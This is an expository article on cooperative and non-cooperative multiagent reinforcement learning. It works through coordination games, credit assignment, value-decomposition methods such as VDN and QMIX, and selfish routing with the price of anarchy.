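# Cooperative and Non-Cooperative Multiagent Learning: Local Rewards, Collective Outcomes, Air Traffic and Voting

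## What separates cooperative from non-cooperative learning agents?

Multiagent learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents adapt to the same environment at the same time. Common examples are robots in a warehouse, bidding programs in an auction and self-driving cars at a junction. The payoff from an agent's action depends on what the others do, and they are learning too. Researchers divide these systems by their payoffs. In cooperative learning the agents work towards a common goal, while in non-cooperative learning each agent pursues its own payoff, which may agree with the others' payoffs, conflict with them, or do some of both.

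Whether learning agents are cooperative affects what a designer can change. An engineer who trains software agents to space out aircraft can choose each agent's reward. Someone designing an election has to work on the voting rule instead, because nobody can choose voters' preferences for them.

### Learning from rewards

An agent is a program, machine or person that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. After an action, it receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes reinforcement learning as the search for a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards.

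The simplest learner keeps one number, V(a), for each action a: its current estimate of what that action is worth. Each time it takes a and receives a reward R, it applies the update

V(a) ← (1 − λ)V(a) + λR

where λ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.1, V(a) starts at 0 and the action brings 10 every time. The estimate rises to 1, then 1.9, then 2.71, closing a tenth of the remaining gap at each step. When rewards vary, V(a) hovers around their average, with recent rewards counting most. A larger λ tracks changes faster but reacts more to luck.

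The agent still needs a way to choose actions based on its estimates. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) describes a common policy that takes the action with the highest estimate most of the time and a random action with some small probability ε. Without the random actions, an agent could settle early on a mediocre action and never discover a better one.

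The one-line update above is a simplified form of Q-learning, a standard algorithm for problems in which the agent moves between many situations, called states. Q-learning keeps a value for every pair of state and action, and adds to R an estimate of the next state's value. It reduces to the one-line update when there is a single state and future rewards have no weight.

An independent learner applies a rule like this to its own actions and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, give the version for several agents and identify its weakness. Agent i's reward depends on everybody's actions, but its table has entries only for its own, so the estimate V(a) is an average over whatever the others were doing. This is harmless while the others act with steady frequencies,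 but once they adapt, the average may reflect behaviour they have already dropped.

### Two small games

Game theory provides terms for describing situations in which each agent's payoff depends on what every agent does. A normal-form game lists the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. For example, two robots must meet at either the dock or the gate to hand over a parcel, and the dock is closer. In each cell, robot A's payoff comes first.

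| | B goes to the dock | B goes to the gate |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to the dock | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to the gate | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game because the robots have the same goal and only need to choose the same place. Suppose B goes to the dock with probability p. If A learns independently, it will come to value the dock at about 2p and the gate at about 1 − p, so it will prefer the dock whenever p is above one third.

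The prisoner's dilemma has a different structure. The police question two suspects separately, and each can confess ("defect") or stay silent ("cooperate"). These are the payoffs that Tuyls and Stone, in *Multiagent Learning Paradigms*, use:

| | B defects | B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| A defects | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |
| A cooperates | 0, 5 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. If uᵢ is the payoff to agent i, aᵢ is its action and a₋ᵢ is the actions of everyone else, this means that uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative action a′ᵢ. The parcel game has two equilibria, both robots at the dock and both at the gate. If the robots may randomise, there is a third, in which each goes to the dock one time in three and earns only 2/3 on average. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for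 both to defect, since defecting brings 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector.

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one agent better off and nobody worse off. This follows the notion of dominance defined in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007). Social welfare measures the group's overall benefit, usually as the sum of individual payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement and raises social welfare from 2 to 6. Moving from one-sided defection to mutual cooperation also raises welfare, from 5 to 6, but it is not a Pareto improvement because the defector's payoff drops from 5 to 3.

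### The formal split

Most of the literature draws this distinction in Markov games, where the agents' joint action produces rewards and also moves the system from one state to another. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) expresses the cooperative case as R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N = R, where Rᵢ is the reward function of agent i. All N agents therefore receive the same reward after every joint action. The parcel game meets this condition.

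In the non-cooperative case, each agent has its own Rᵢ. If the rewards add up to zero in every outcome, the game is zero-sum. With two players, one side's gain is then the other's loss, as in chess or two-handed poker. With three or more, the label is less informative because two players can gain together at the expense of a third. In mixed-motive games, the players' interests neither coincide nor directly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both suspects prefer mutual silence to mutual confession, but each would still rather confess. Du and colleagues also include here games in which two teams compete while the members of each team collaborate.

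Agents can be fully cooperative without identical rewards. If one agent receives 2R and another receives R + 5, they rank all outcomes the same way, so their interests never conflict. Identical rewards do make it easy to see that the best outcome is always a Nash equilibrium. If an agent could gain by deviating from the joint action with the highest common payoff, every agent would gain, so that payoff would not have been the highest. This isn't guaranteed in mixed-motive games. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the greatest welfare, but each player can gain by defecting.

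Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly use three classes: cooperative, competitive and mixed-motive. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) defines them by the reward equations above. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test of AI models that take in images as well as text, sorts its games the same way. The card game Hanabi is cooperative, Pong is competitive, and Coin Dilemma, adapted from a classic social dilemma, is mixed-motive.

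There is a good mathematical reason to treat zero-sum games separately. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which presents a set of mixed-motive test environments, notes that games with fully shared rewards and games with strictly opposed rewards both have a clean theory. When agents share a reward, the problem is to find the joint policy that maximises it. When their rewards are strictly opposed, each side can look for the policy with the best worst case, which is the minimax solution. Neither method applies to the games in between. Shoham and colleagues had reported much the same pattern twenty years earlier. Extensions of Q-learning had done well in zero-sum and shared-reward games, but less well in other games. *Coopetition-Gym v1* adds that test suites have long favoured the two extremes, although supply chains, joint ventures and research consortia involve mixed motives.

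*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) looks instead at how tightly rewards are coupled in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Identical rewards and exactly opposed rewards are both tightly coupled, while rewards in a mixed system can be loosely coupled. For instance, an agent may raise its own reward by collecting a resource without directly lowering anyone else's. The less an agent's reward depends on the others' actions, the less their learning disturbs its own. An independent learner may therefore find a shared reward harder to interpret than a reward of its own, because a shared reward can depend on what every agent does. This contradicts the intuition that sharing a goal should make learning easier.

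Cheruiyot and colleagues divide the field differently, into three classes. In federated learning, a central server typically collects what the agents have learned, averages it and sends it back. In decentralised learning, agents pass what they have learned to their neighbours. In noncooperative learning, each agent has a distinct reward that depends on everybody's actions. This scheme mixes two criteria, because federated and decentralised systems differ in who communicates with whom, while the noncooperative class is distinguished by its incentives. The decentralised class can even include agents that pursue individual rewards, so one has to consider communication and incentives separately.

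### Whose goal, and which signal?

The formal definition conflates whose goal the system serves with what reward each agent learns from, although a designer can choose these independently. The system objective, G, measures how well the whole group does. An agent may learn from a shared reward, which is identical for every agent and usually G itself, or from a local reward, which reflects only how things went for that agent. All four combinations of goal and reward occur.

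| | Everyone learns from the same number | Each learns from its own number |
|---|---|---|
| One designer's goal | Robots gather rocks, and each receives the team's total as its reward | Robots gather rocks, and each receives its own haul as its reward |
| Each agent's own goal | Business partners split all profit equally | Rival traders each keep what they earn |

The rock-gathering robots are an example from Panait and Luke's survey, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. When the robots learn separately, the experimenter can divide the team's reward equally or according to how many items each robot brought in. Panait and Luke call learning cooperative if the experimenter's design aims to encourage cooperation, even if the agents end up failing to cooperate. They do not limit the term to equal rewards, and they note that much of the literature also uses it more broadly, especially when dealing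 with credit assignment (working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result).

That definition fits how engineers talk, but it cannot predict behaviour. Two robots that each learn from their own haul may race for the same rock and leave another lying, even if their designers intended them to cooperate. One has to look at the rewards to know what the robots will learn, and at G to know whether the result is any good.

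Du and colleagues describe a formal version of the upper right-hand cell. The agents have different reward functions, which may be private, and the aim is to raise the average reward, R̄ = (1/N) ΣRᵢ. Identical rewards are the special case in which every Rᵢ equals that average. In the general case, an agent cannot compute the average from its own reward, which is why research in this area focuses heavily on what the agents should tell each other.

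Tuyls and Stone draw a similar distinction based on what the designer controls. A programmer who controls one agent among strangers will try to raise that agent's own payoff. If the programmer controls every agent's learning rule, the aim can become the sum of payoffs, even though the game and the rewards are unchanged. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the goal then changes from doing well against whichever agent is present to getting both agents to settle on cooperation. Tuyls and Stone also consider designers who control none of the agents and can set only the rules of interaction, as in an auction for outside bidders. Voting belongs in this last group. All voters get the same winner but value that winner differently, so a shared outcome does not give them a shared reward.

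### Three meanings of "cooperative"

In machine learning, "cooperative" usually describes the reward. A cooperative game, or team game, gives all agents the same payoff, and it still counts as cooperative if they coordinate badly.

Elsewhere, "cooperative" describes conduct. A suspect who stays silent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates, even though the players share no reward. Self-interest alone can lead to such conduct when the same players meet repeatedly. Powers and colleagues discuss tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Constant defection against tit-for-tat earns 1 a round in the long run, while constant cooperation earns 3, so a selfish opponent that expects to keep playing does better to cooperate. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) stress in *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* that players in a noncooperative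 game may still help each other. The game is called noncooperative because no outside authority makes them do so, and any coordination lasts only if each player finds it worthwhile.

Cooperative game theory, a separate branch of mathematics, assumes that players can form coalitions and make enforceable agreements. It studies which coalitions will form and how they will divide the proceeds. Suppose the two suspects could sign a contract and transfer payoffs between them. Each can guarantee itself 1 by defecting alone, but together they can secure 6. Cooperative theory treats the 6 as attainable and studies how to divide it. Any division that gives each at least 1 leaves neither with a reason to leave the agreement, and the symmetry of the game suggests 3 each. A noncooperative analysis would first have to explain how the contract is enforced. Although learning systems with a shared reward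 are also called cooperative, they have little to do with this branch, because agents that all receive the same reward have nothing to divide.

### What is multiagent learning for?

Shoham, Powers and Grenager presented a first version of their article at a workshop in 2002, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2007 with a set of replies. Their complaint was that researchers kept inventing learning rules and checking whether these converged to a Nash equilibrium, often without explaining why convergence was worth having. They identified five agendas that the field had tended to mix up:

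- Computational work uses learning as a way to calculate properties of a game. Fictitious play, in which each player responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves, began in 1951 as a method for finding equilibria.
- Descriptive work looks for learning rules that match how people, animals or organisations behave.
- Normative work asks which learning rules are in equilibrium with each other, so that no player would gain by switching to a different rule.
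- Prescriptive, cooperative work asks how agents should learn when a designer has spread the control of one system over many local controllers.
- Prescriptive, non-cooperative work asks how a single agent should learn in order to earn a high reward among other agents that may also be learning.

The two prescriptive agendas correspond to shared and separate payoffs, and Shoham and colleagues judge them by different standards. They judge the cooperative agenda by the value of the joint policy, weighed against the computation, communication and time needed to learn it. Equilibrium analysis rarely matters there, they argue, because "the agents have no freedom to deviate from the prescribed algorithm".

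Research in the non-cooperative agenda judges an agent by its own reward against a stated class of opponents. Those opponents may be learning too, and Shoham and colleagues use a small game to show that learning then cannot be separated from teaching. The row player gets 2 from Down if the column player answers Left and 4 if the answer is Right. Up gives 1 or 3, so Down is always better by 1. But a column player who sees Down repeated will learn to answer Left, which gives the row player 2, while one who sees Up repeated will learn to answer Right, which gives the row player 3. The row player therefore does better by teaching the column player to answer Right than by choosing the best action of the moment. Powers and colleagues turned the agenda into a formal criterion, which requires an algorithm to do well against a chosen class of opponents, protect itself if its opponents fall outside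 that class, and coordinate with copies of itself when that is beneficial.

The replies accepted the call for clarity but disputed how the field had been divided into agendas. Erev and Roth (2007), in *Multi-agent learning and the descriptive value of simple models*, supported the descriptive agenda, arguing that in some multi-agent settings, surprisingly simple models without foresight predict how people learn. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, objected that the agendas relied too heavily on game theory. In simulated robot soccer, a player has ten teammates and eleven opponents and must make decisions ten times a second on incomplete information. One can in principle describe this as a game, but Stone saw little hope of finding its equilibria with the methods of the time and thought the description did little to help build a good team.

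Tuyls and Parsons (2007), in *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, argue that the two prescriptive agendas ultimately merge, because most real agents cooperate with some of their peers and compete with others. Their example, taken from earlier work on negotiation, is the school run. Each parent wants only to get their own children to school quickly, but parents may still share the driving because it saves everyone time. From a distance, the result looks like a well-run system of distributed control, even though no team reward produced it.

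The school run supports only the claim that self-interest can produce something that resembles central control when the payoffs allow it. Sharing the driving is a Pareto improvement that each parent has a reason to keep up. A prisoner's dilemma played once has no such outcome.

On equilibrium, though, Tuyls and Parsons have the better argument. They use equilibria to predict which states a system of adapting agents will settle into. Learning does not always settle, since agents can keep cycling as they adapt to each other's changes, but when it does, the resting point matters whether or not one designer owns all the agents. Suppose the two parcel robots start out going mostly to the gate. Each then learns, correctly, that the gate is the better choice given what the other does, and both can stay there earning 1 when going to the dock together would earn them 2. This can happen even though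 their rewards are identical and neither robot is free to depart from its algorithm.

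## Why is a shared goal still hard to learn?

The two parcel robots can settle at the gate even though they have no conflict of interest. In the lecture slides *Multi-agent RL Cooperative Case*, Parr (2024) says researchers generally consider the shared-reward case one of the easier ones, because the agents can be treated as one big agent that chooses everyone's action at once. Parr adds that this isn't quite right unless the agents communicate fully at every decision. When they choose separately, each has to work out how much its own action contributed to the team's reward, settle on the same solution as its teammates, and keep learning while those teammates change their behaviour.

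### Finding one agent's effect in the team's reward

Suppose n agents all receive the same reward G, which is the sum of their contributions, G = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ. If the contributions vary independently and each has variance σ², the variance of G is nσ², and agent i's own contribution accounts for 1/n of it. That share falls from half with two agents to 5% with 20, where the other 95% of the variation in an agent's reward comes from the other agents.

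An agent needs many more trials to learn from G than from its own contribution. Suppose 20 agents each choose between a useful action that adds 1 to G and a useless one that adds nothing, and all start by choosing at random. Each agent compares its average reward after each action. The true difference is 1, but the other 19 agents add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.2. For the difference to equal two standard errors, the agent has to try each action 38 times. With n agents, it has to try each action 2(n − 1) times, or about 400 times for 200 agents. An agent that learned only from its own contribution would need to try each action once.

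This noise is worst at the start, when all the agents are exploring, and it shrinks as their behavior becomes more stable. It is a likely reason the shared reward did poorly in air-traffic simulations. A purely local reward removes the noise but can lead agents to compete for the same rock. Some designers therefore use difference rewards, which subtract from G the value G would have had without the agent.

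Credit assignment can also fail in a team of two. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe a "lazy agent" problem. In their simulated soccer example, two players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes the better scorer. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to avoid shooting. The reward accurately reflects the weaker player's current skill, but the player then gets no practice, and the team is left with one active player.

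### Teammates that keep changing

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that an action taken in a given situation keeps leading to the same distribution of rewards and next situations. Teammates that are still learning break this assumption, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. This problem, called non-stationarity, can make training oscillate or fail to converge.

In the parcel robot example, A's estimates can go stale when B changes its behavior. Suppose B has been going to the dock 80% of the time, so A values the dock at 1.6 and the gate at 0.2. B then switches to going to the gate 80% of the time, which makes the gate worth 0.8 to A and the dock only 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's estimate for the dock falls close to 0.4 within a few dozen rounds. That is still above its old estimate of 0.2 for the gate, so A keeps going to the dock and updates its estimate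 for the gate only when it explores. If A picks at random between the two places one round in ten, it visits the gate once every 20 rounds on average. It needs about four visits before the gate looks better, which takes around 80 rounds. By then B may have switched back to the dock because A was still going there.

### The climbing game

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, asked whether agents do better if they pay attention to each other. They compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which observe their teammates' actions and keep a value for every combination. In a game with two agents and three actions each, an independent learner stores three values and a joint-action learner stores nine. The joint-action learner also counts how often its partner has chosen each action. It then rates its own action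 a by the expected value

EV(a) = Σ_b Pr(b) Q(a, b)

where Q(a, b) is its estimate for the combination and Pr(b) is how often the partner has played b.

Claus and Boutilier began with a game that gives both agents a reward of 10 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Independent learners and joint-action learners both soon coordinated, and the joint-action learners were only slightly faster. Seeing the partner's actions helped so little because averaging Q(a, b) over the partner's past behaviour gives roughly the number that an independent learner reaches by averaging its rewards directly.

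Their climbing game is harder. Both agents receive the number in the cell.

| | A plays a₀ | A plays a₁ | A plays a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B plays b₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| B plays b₁ | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| B plays b₂ | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, when A plays a₀ and B plays b₀. But early in training both agents choose mostly at random. With a random partner, A's average reward is −6.3 from a₀, −7.7 from a₁ and 3.7 from a₂. B's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Each agent therefore learns that its third action is best and that the action needed to reach 11 is a bad choice, which is correct given how its partner is behaving. If B divided its other choices equally between b₁ and b₂, it would have to play b₀ about 65% of the time before a₀ became A's best action.

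In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, agents A and B started out playing a₂ and b₂, for a reward of 5. While A mostly stuck to a₂, B found through exploration that b₁ gave a reward of 6. A then found that a₁ gave 7 against b₁, and they stayed with that pair. From there, the reward is −30 if only A switches to a₀ or only B switches to b₀, so they can reach 11 only if both switch at once.

Claus and Boutilier also argue that both kinds of learner will almost surely reach an equilibrium in repeated games with a shared reward. This requires, among other things, that agents keep trying every action but explore less and less over time. That equilibrium need not be the best one, and declining exploration can make convergence very slow. For example, an agent that has seen its partner play b₂ a thousand times needs a lot of contrary evidence to revise its beliefs.

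The penalty game shows how a large possible loss can keep agents from learning the best joint actions. Two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 10 if both play the first or both play the third, and 2 if both play the second. If one plays the first and the other the third, they receive a penalty k, and all other combinations give 0. With a partner who chooses uniformly at random, the first and third actions each have an expected reward of (10 + k)/3, and the second has 2/3, so the second looks best whenever k is below −8. In the experiments, the learners became less likely to reach 10 as the penalty grew.

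### Giving teammates the benefit of the doubt

A joint-action learner that has sampled every combination of actions can at least tell when another combination pays more than the one it has settled on. Claus and Boutilier used this information to make exploration more optimistic. In their first variant, an agent rated each action by the most it could earn if its partner chose the best matching action. This did badly in the penalty game with k = −10, because two combinations pay 10 and the agents had no way to agree on one. When agents instead weighted the best-case payoff by the chance that the partner would choose the matching action, they ended up earning 10 every time. An equal mix of the best-case payoff and the ordinary expected value had the same result and earned more along the way. Claus and Boutilier called these experiments preliminary.

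Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, did something similar without observing the partner's actions. A lenient learner always updates its estimate when a reward is higher than expected. It ignores most low rewards from an action it has rarely tried, because the partner was probably still exploring, and ignores fewer as it repeats the action. In the climbing game, the agents reached 11 in about 99.2% of runs of 7,500 moves.

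Optimistic agents can overvalue an action when rewards depend on luck. Panait and colleagues tested a version of the game in which every joint action gave one of two rewards at random. Joint action (b, b), for example, gave 14 or 0, for an average of 7. Lenient agents at first valued b at 14, then corrected the estimate as they started to count the low rewards. They still found the best joint action in about 935 of 1,000 runs, compared with roughly 400 for an earlier method that favours actions with a high maximum reward.

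Panait and colleagues connect these failures to relative overgeneralisation, a bias towards actions that do fairly well with many partners over an action that does very well with only one. They point out that this bias isn't always a mistake. If a teammate may malfunction, a safe payoff of 5 can be preferable to a payoff of 11 that turns into −30 when one agent makes an error.

### Training together, acting apart

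If one learner chose actions for the whole team, it could compare joint actions directly, and its environment would no longer include teammates whose behavior changes. However, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Twenty agents with five actions each have 5²⁰ joint actions, or about 95 trillion. The central learner would also need every agent's observations for each decision. Sunehag and colleagues found that central control could fail with just two agents, because one of them became lazy.

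Since about 2017, the usual compromise has been centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm can use the full state of the environment and every agent's actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. One family of methods trains each policy with a centralised critic, a network needed only during training that estimates how good the team's situation or joint action is.

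Giving the critic the state and the joint action only partly resolves non-stationarity during training, though *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it as resolving the problem. The immediate reward and the next state no longer depend on guesses about teammates, but the reward over the rest of the episode still depends on policies that are changing.

Value decomposition, the other main family, splits the team's value into parts that the agents can maximise separately. Sunehag and colleagues' value-decomposition networks (VDN) use a sum:

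Q_tot = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far. Training adjusts all the parts together so that their sum predicts the shared reward, and no agent needs a reward of its own. When each agent picks the action with its highest Qᵢ, the sum is also highest.

Value decomposition deals with much of the noise in the earlier example with 20 agents. An independent learner treats the other 19 agents' contributions as chance, while value decomposition fits a sum with a separate term for each agent. The game has only 21 unknowns (a baseline and one effect for each agent), so 21 sufficiently varied rounds would determine them. Sunehag and colleagues tested nine designs in two-player mazes where agents saw only a small area around them. Value decomposition did much better than independent learning or central control.

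But a sum is too simple for many tasks. Suppose two agents earn 8 if both play B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. The closest approximation that adds a separate value for each agent's action gives these outcomes 6.5, 2.5 and −1.5. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) tests VDN on a task where one agent first chooses between this game and a safe payoff of 7 for the team. VDN underestimated the payoff of 8, so the agent chose the safe 7.

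QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues had introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the agents' values. It imposes one condition, called monotonicity:

∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

In QMIX, raising one agent's value can never lower the team's value, so each agent can maximise its own value separately. Finding the best joint action for 20 agents therefore takes 20 small searches instead of one search through 95 trillion combinations. QMIX enforces this by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network, though the weights can depend on the full state during training. In the two-step game, it correctly learned the payoff of 8 and chose it. On the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of 14 battles in which a separate agent controls each unit, QMIX had the highest average win rate of the methods Rashid and colleagues compared.

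### Games that monotonic mixing cannot represent

Monotonicity requires each agent to rank its actions in the same order whatever its teammates do at that moment. QMIX therefore cannot exactly represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what the others choose at the same time, as *QMIX* (2018) acknowledged. Even the parcel game is like this, because the dock is better if the other robot is there and the gate is better otherwise.

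The approximation can still lead the robots to the best choice. If all four combinations in the parcel game occur equally often, the closest monotonic fit gives 2 to the meeting at the dock and 1/3 to everything else. It badly undervalues a meeting at the gate, but the robots still go to the dock because it has the highest value. *MAVEN* (2019) makes the general point that QMIX can misrepresent the values and still learn the best policy.

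In other games, the error changes which actions the agents choose. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests a game in which two agents earn 12 if both play A, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Action A is better than B when the partner plays A and worse when the partner plays B, but QMIX must rank an agent's actions the same way whatever the partner does. It ranked B higher, estimated the value of the best joint action at −12 and ended up with 0. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) reports a similar case and shows that more computing power or exploration would not fix it, because the error comes from the limited set of functions QMIX can represent.

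Hu and colleagues dropped the constraint. Without it, the network can predict every payoff correctly even when the agents' separate values are highest for the wrong actions. They proved that, in a game with one state, such solutions are unstable if agents mostly choose the actions they currently rate highest. Small changes push learning away from these solutions, while solutions that lead agents to the best joint action are stable. Their version found the payoff of 12, and also beat QMIX and two more elaborate methods on three StarCraft maps and three simulated football tasks.

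The proof doesn't extend to games with many states, and the StarCraft and football agents also received a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations and used a different learning target from standard QMIX. Hu and colleagues report that more exploration alone did not improve the original QMIX, which suggests that removing the constraint mattered. Still, the StarCraft and football results reflect all of these changes combined.

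### What current benchmarks show

By 2026, VDN and QMIX were mostly used as baselines, and many comparisons focused on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly in small steps. Independent PPO (IPPO) gives each agent a critic that uses only local information, while multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) uses a centralised critic. In tests on *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator for comparing these methods, both performed well in most scenarios, but IPPO beat MAPPO in three of them, so the centralised critic's extra information did not always help. Among methods based on Q-learning, QMIX beat independent learners in several scenarios.

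This may be weaker support for independent learning than it seems, because modern "independent" agents are often less independent than Claus and Boutilier's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they do especially well when they have similar roles and share parameters, which means that every agent's experience trains the same network. According to *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a shared network makes better use of data but is less specialised, while separate networks can fit each role but usually need more training to settle.

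Some benchmarks may also be easier than they appear. Agents that see only part of the environment should have to remember what they have seen and infer what their teammates know. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tested this by comparing the scores of IPPO and MAPPO agents trained with and without memory in 37 scenarios from widely used test suites. Memory gave a reliable advantage in only 43% of scenarios. Coordination was common, but agents often coordinated by matching their actions at the same moment, with little sign that they were responding to what their partners had done earlier. Such conventions can fail with an unfamiliar partner. A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that a method lets agents coordinate when they know different things.

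A team's score can also hide poor coordination. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a test in which agents choose tasks spread over a map. If several pick the same task, the closest one keeps it and the others lose their turn. Across several types of algorithm, teams with almost identical total rewards differed substantially in how they coordinated. Adding a penalty for choosing the same task changed the agents' behaviour but hardly changed their task reward. If such clashes barely affect the team's reward, agents that learn from it alone have little reason to avoid them.

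## How can agents that each learn well produce a bad result for the group?

A local reward removes much of the noise that makes a shared reward hard to learn from, but it also leaves out any harm the agent does to others. Each agent can therefore learn which action is best for itself, while the group ends up worse off than if everyone had acted at random.

Economists call the harm that an agent's choices impose on others a negative externality. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, use this idea to explain why drivers who each pick their fastest route do not generally minimise total travel time, because they don't bear the delay they cause others. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, ask which individual rewards would keep a group of reinforcement learners from a tragedy of the commons, where individual greed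 lowers the value of the whole system.

### Ten drivers and two roads

Ten drivers travel to the same town every morning. Road A always takes 10 minutes. Road B takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Each driver's local reward is minus their own travel time, and the system objective G is minus the total for all ten. If x drivers take road B, the total in minutes is

10(10 − x) + x² = 100 − 10x + x²

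This is lowest when x = 5. Five drivers then take 10 minutes each on A and five take 5 minutes each on B, for a total of 75 minutes.

But a driver on A can save 4 minutes by switching to B, which would take 6 minutes with six drivers. The switch adds a minute to each of the journeys of the five drivers already on B, so the total rises by 1 minute. The table shows further switches.

| Drivers on B | Total minutes | Saving for the next driver to switch to B | Delay to those already on B |
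|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 76 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 79 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | 84 | 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 91 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 100 | | |

With nine drivers on B, the last driver on A would take 10 minutes on either road. With all ten on B, nobody gains by going back to A. Both arrangements are Nash equilibria, with total travel times of 91 and 100 minutes, respectively.

Independent learners will tend towards these equilibria. A driver's estimate for A settles at −10, and B looks better whenever fewer than nine other drivers use it on average. Suppose all ten drivers prefer B but pick a road at random one morning in ten. Each then takes A one morning in 20, and B takes 9.55 minutes on average for a driver who chooses it. All ten are right to prefer B, but their total travel time stays close to 100 minutes. If they tossed a coin every morning instead of learning, the total would average 77.5 minutes.

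When all ten use B, moving five of them to A would be a Pareto improvement, because those five would still take 10 minutes and the other five would take only 5. Agreeing on a change is harder when nine use B, because four drivers would have to accept a journey one minute longer. They might do so if everyone took turns, since each would then average 7.5 minutes. A designer who controls the rewards could instead charge each driver for the delay they cause the others.

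### What the drivers minimise instead

The drivers' switches steadily reduce a quantity, but it isn't total travel time. For each road, add up the journey times as if its drivers had joined one by one:

Φ(x) = 10(10 − x) + (1 + 2 + … + x)

As the number of drivers on B rises from five to ten, Φ goes from 65 to 61, 58, 56, 55 and 55. Each drop equals the saving of the driver who switched. A game is a potential game if a single function changes by the amount that any player gains or loses by changing its own action.

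If drivers switch one at a time, and only to save themselves time, Φ falls with every switch. The number of possible arrangements is finite, so the switching must eventually stop, and it stops at a Nash equilibrium. The same argument applies to every congestion game, in which players choose routes or other resources and the payoff from each resource depends on how many players use it. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) uses this property to show that an equilibrium without randomisation exists in the transport networks it studies.

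Traffic planners rely on a continuous version of Φ. *Scalable and Reliable Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Assignment* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the user equilibrium, in which travellers minimise their own costs, from the system optimum, which minimises the network's total cost. If c(v) is the travel time on a road carrying traffic v, the user equilibrium minimises the sum over all roads of ∫₀ˣ c(v) dv, where x is the road's actual traffic. The system optimum minimises the sum of x·c(x). The integral includes each additional driver's travel time on joining the road but omits the delay that driver causes to those already there.

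Games with a shared reward are also potential games, with G itself as the potential, so any change that helps one agent raises G. Each switch by one of the ten drivers also improves a common quantity, but that quantity is not G.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. For the ten drivers it is 100/75, or 4/3. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, which here is 91/75, or about 1.21.

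*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) studies networks with so many travellers that no single one noticeably affects the traffic. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, the price of anarchy is at most 4/3, however large or complicated the network. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* notes that a network of just two parallel roads can reach this maximum.

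The bound holds only if delays rise gently. If road B instead takes 10 minutes times the tenth power of the share of travellers using it, it has almost no delay until most travellers choose it. Self-interested travellers still all end up on B, taking 10 minutes each, but sending about a fifth of them along A would cut the average to 2.8 minutes. The price of anarchy is about 3.5, and steeper delays can make it arbitrarily large.

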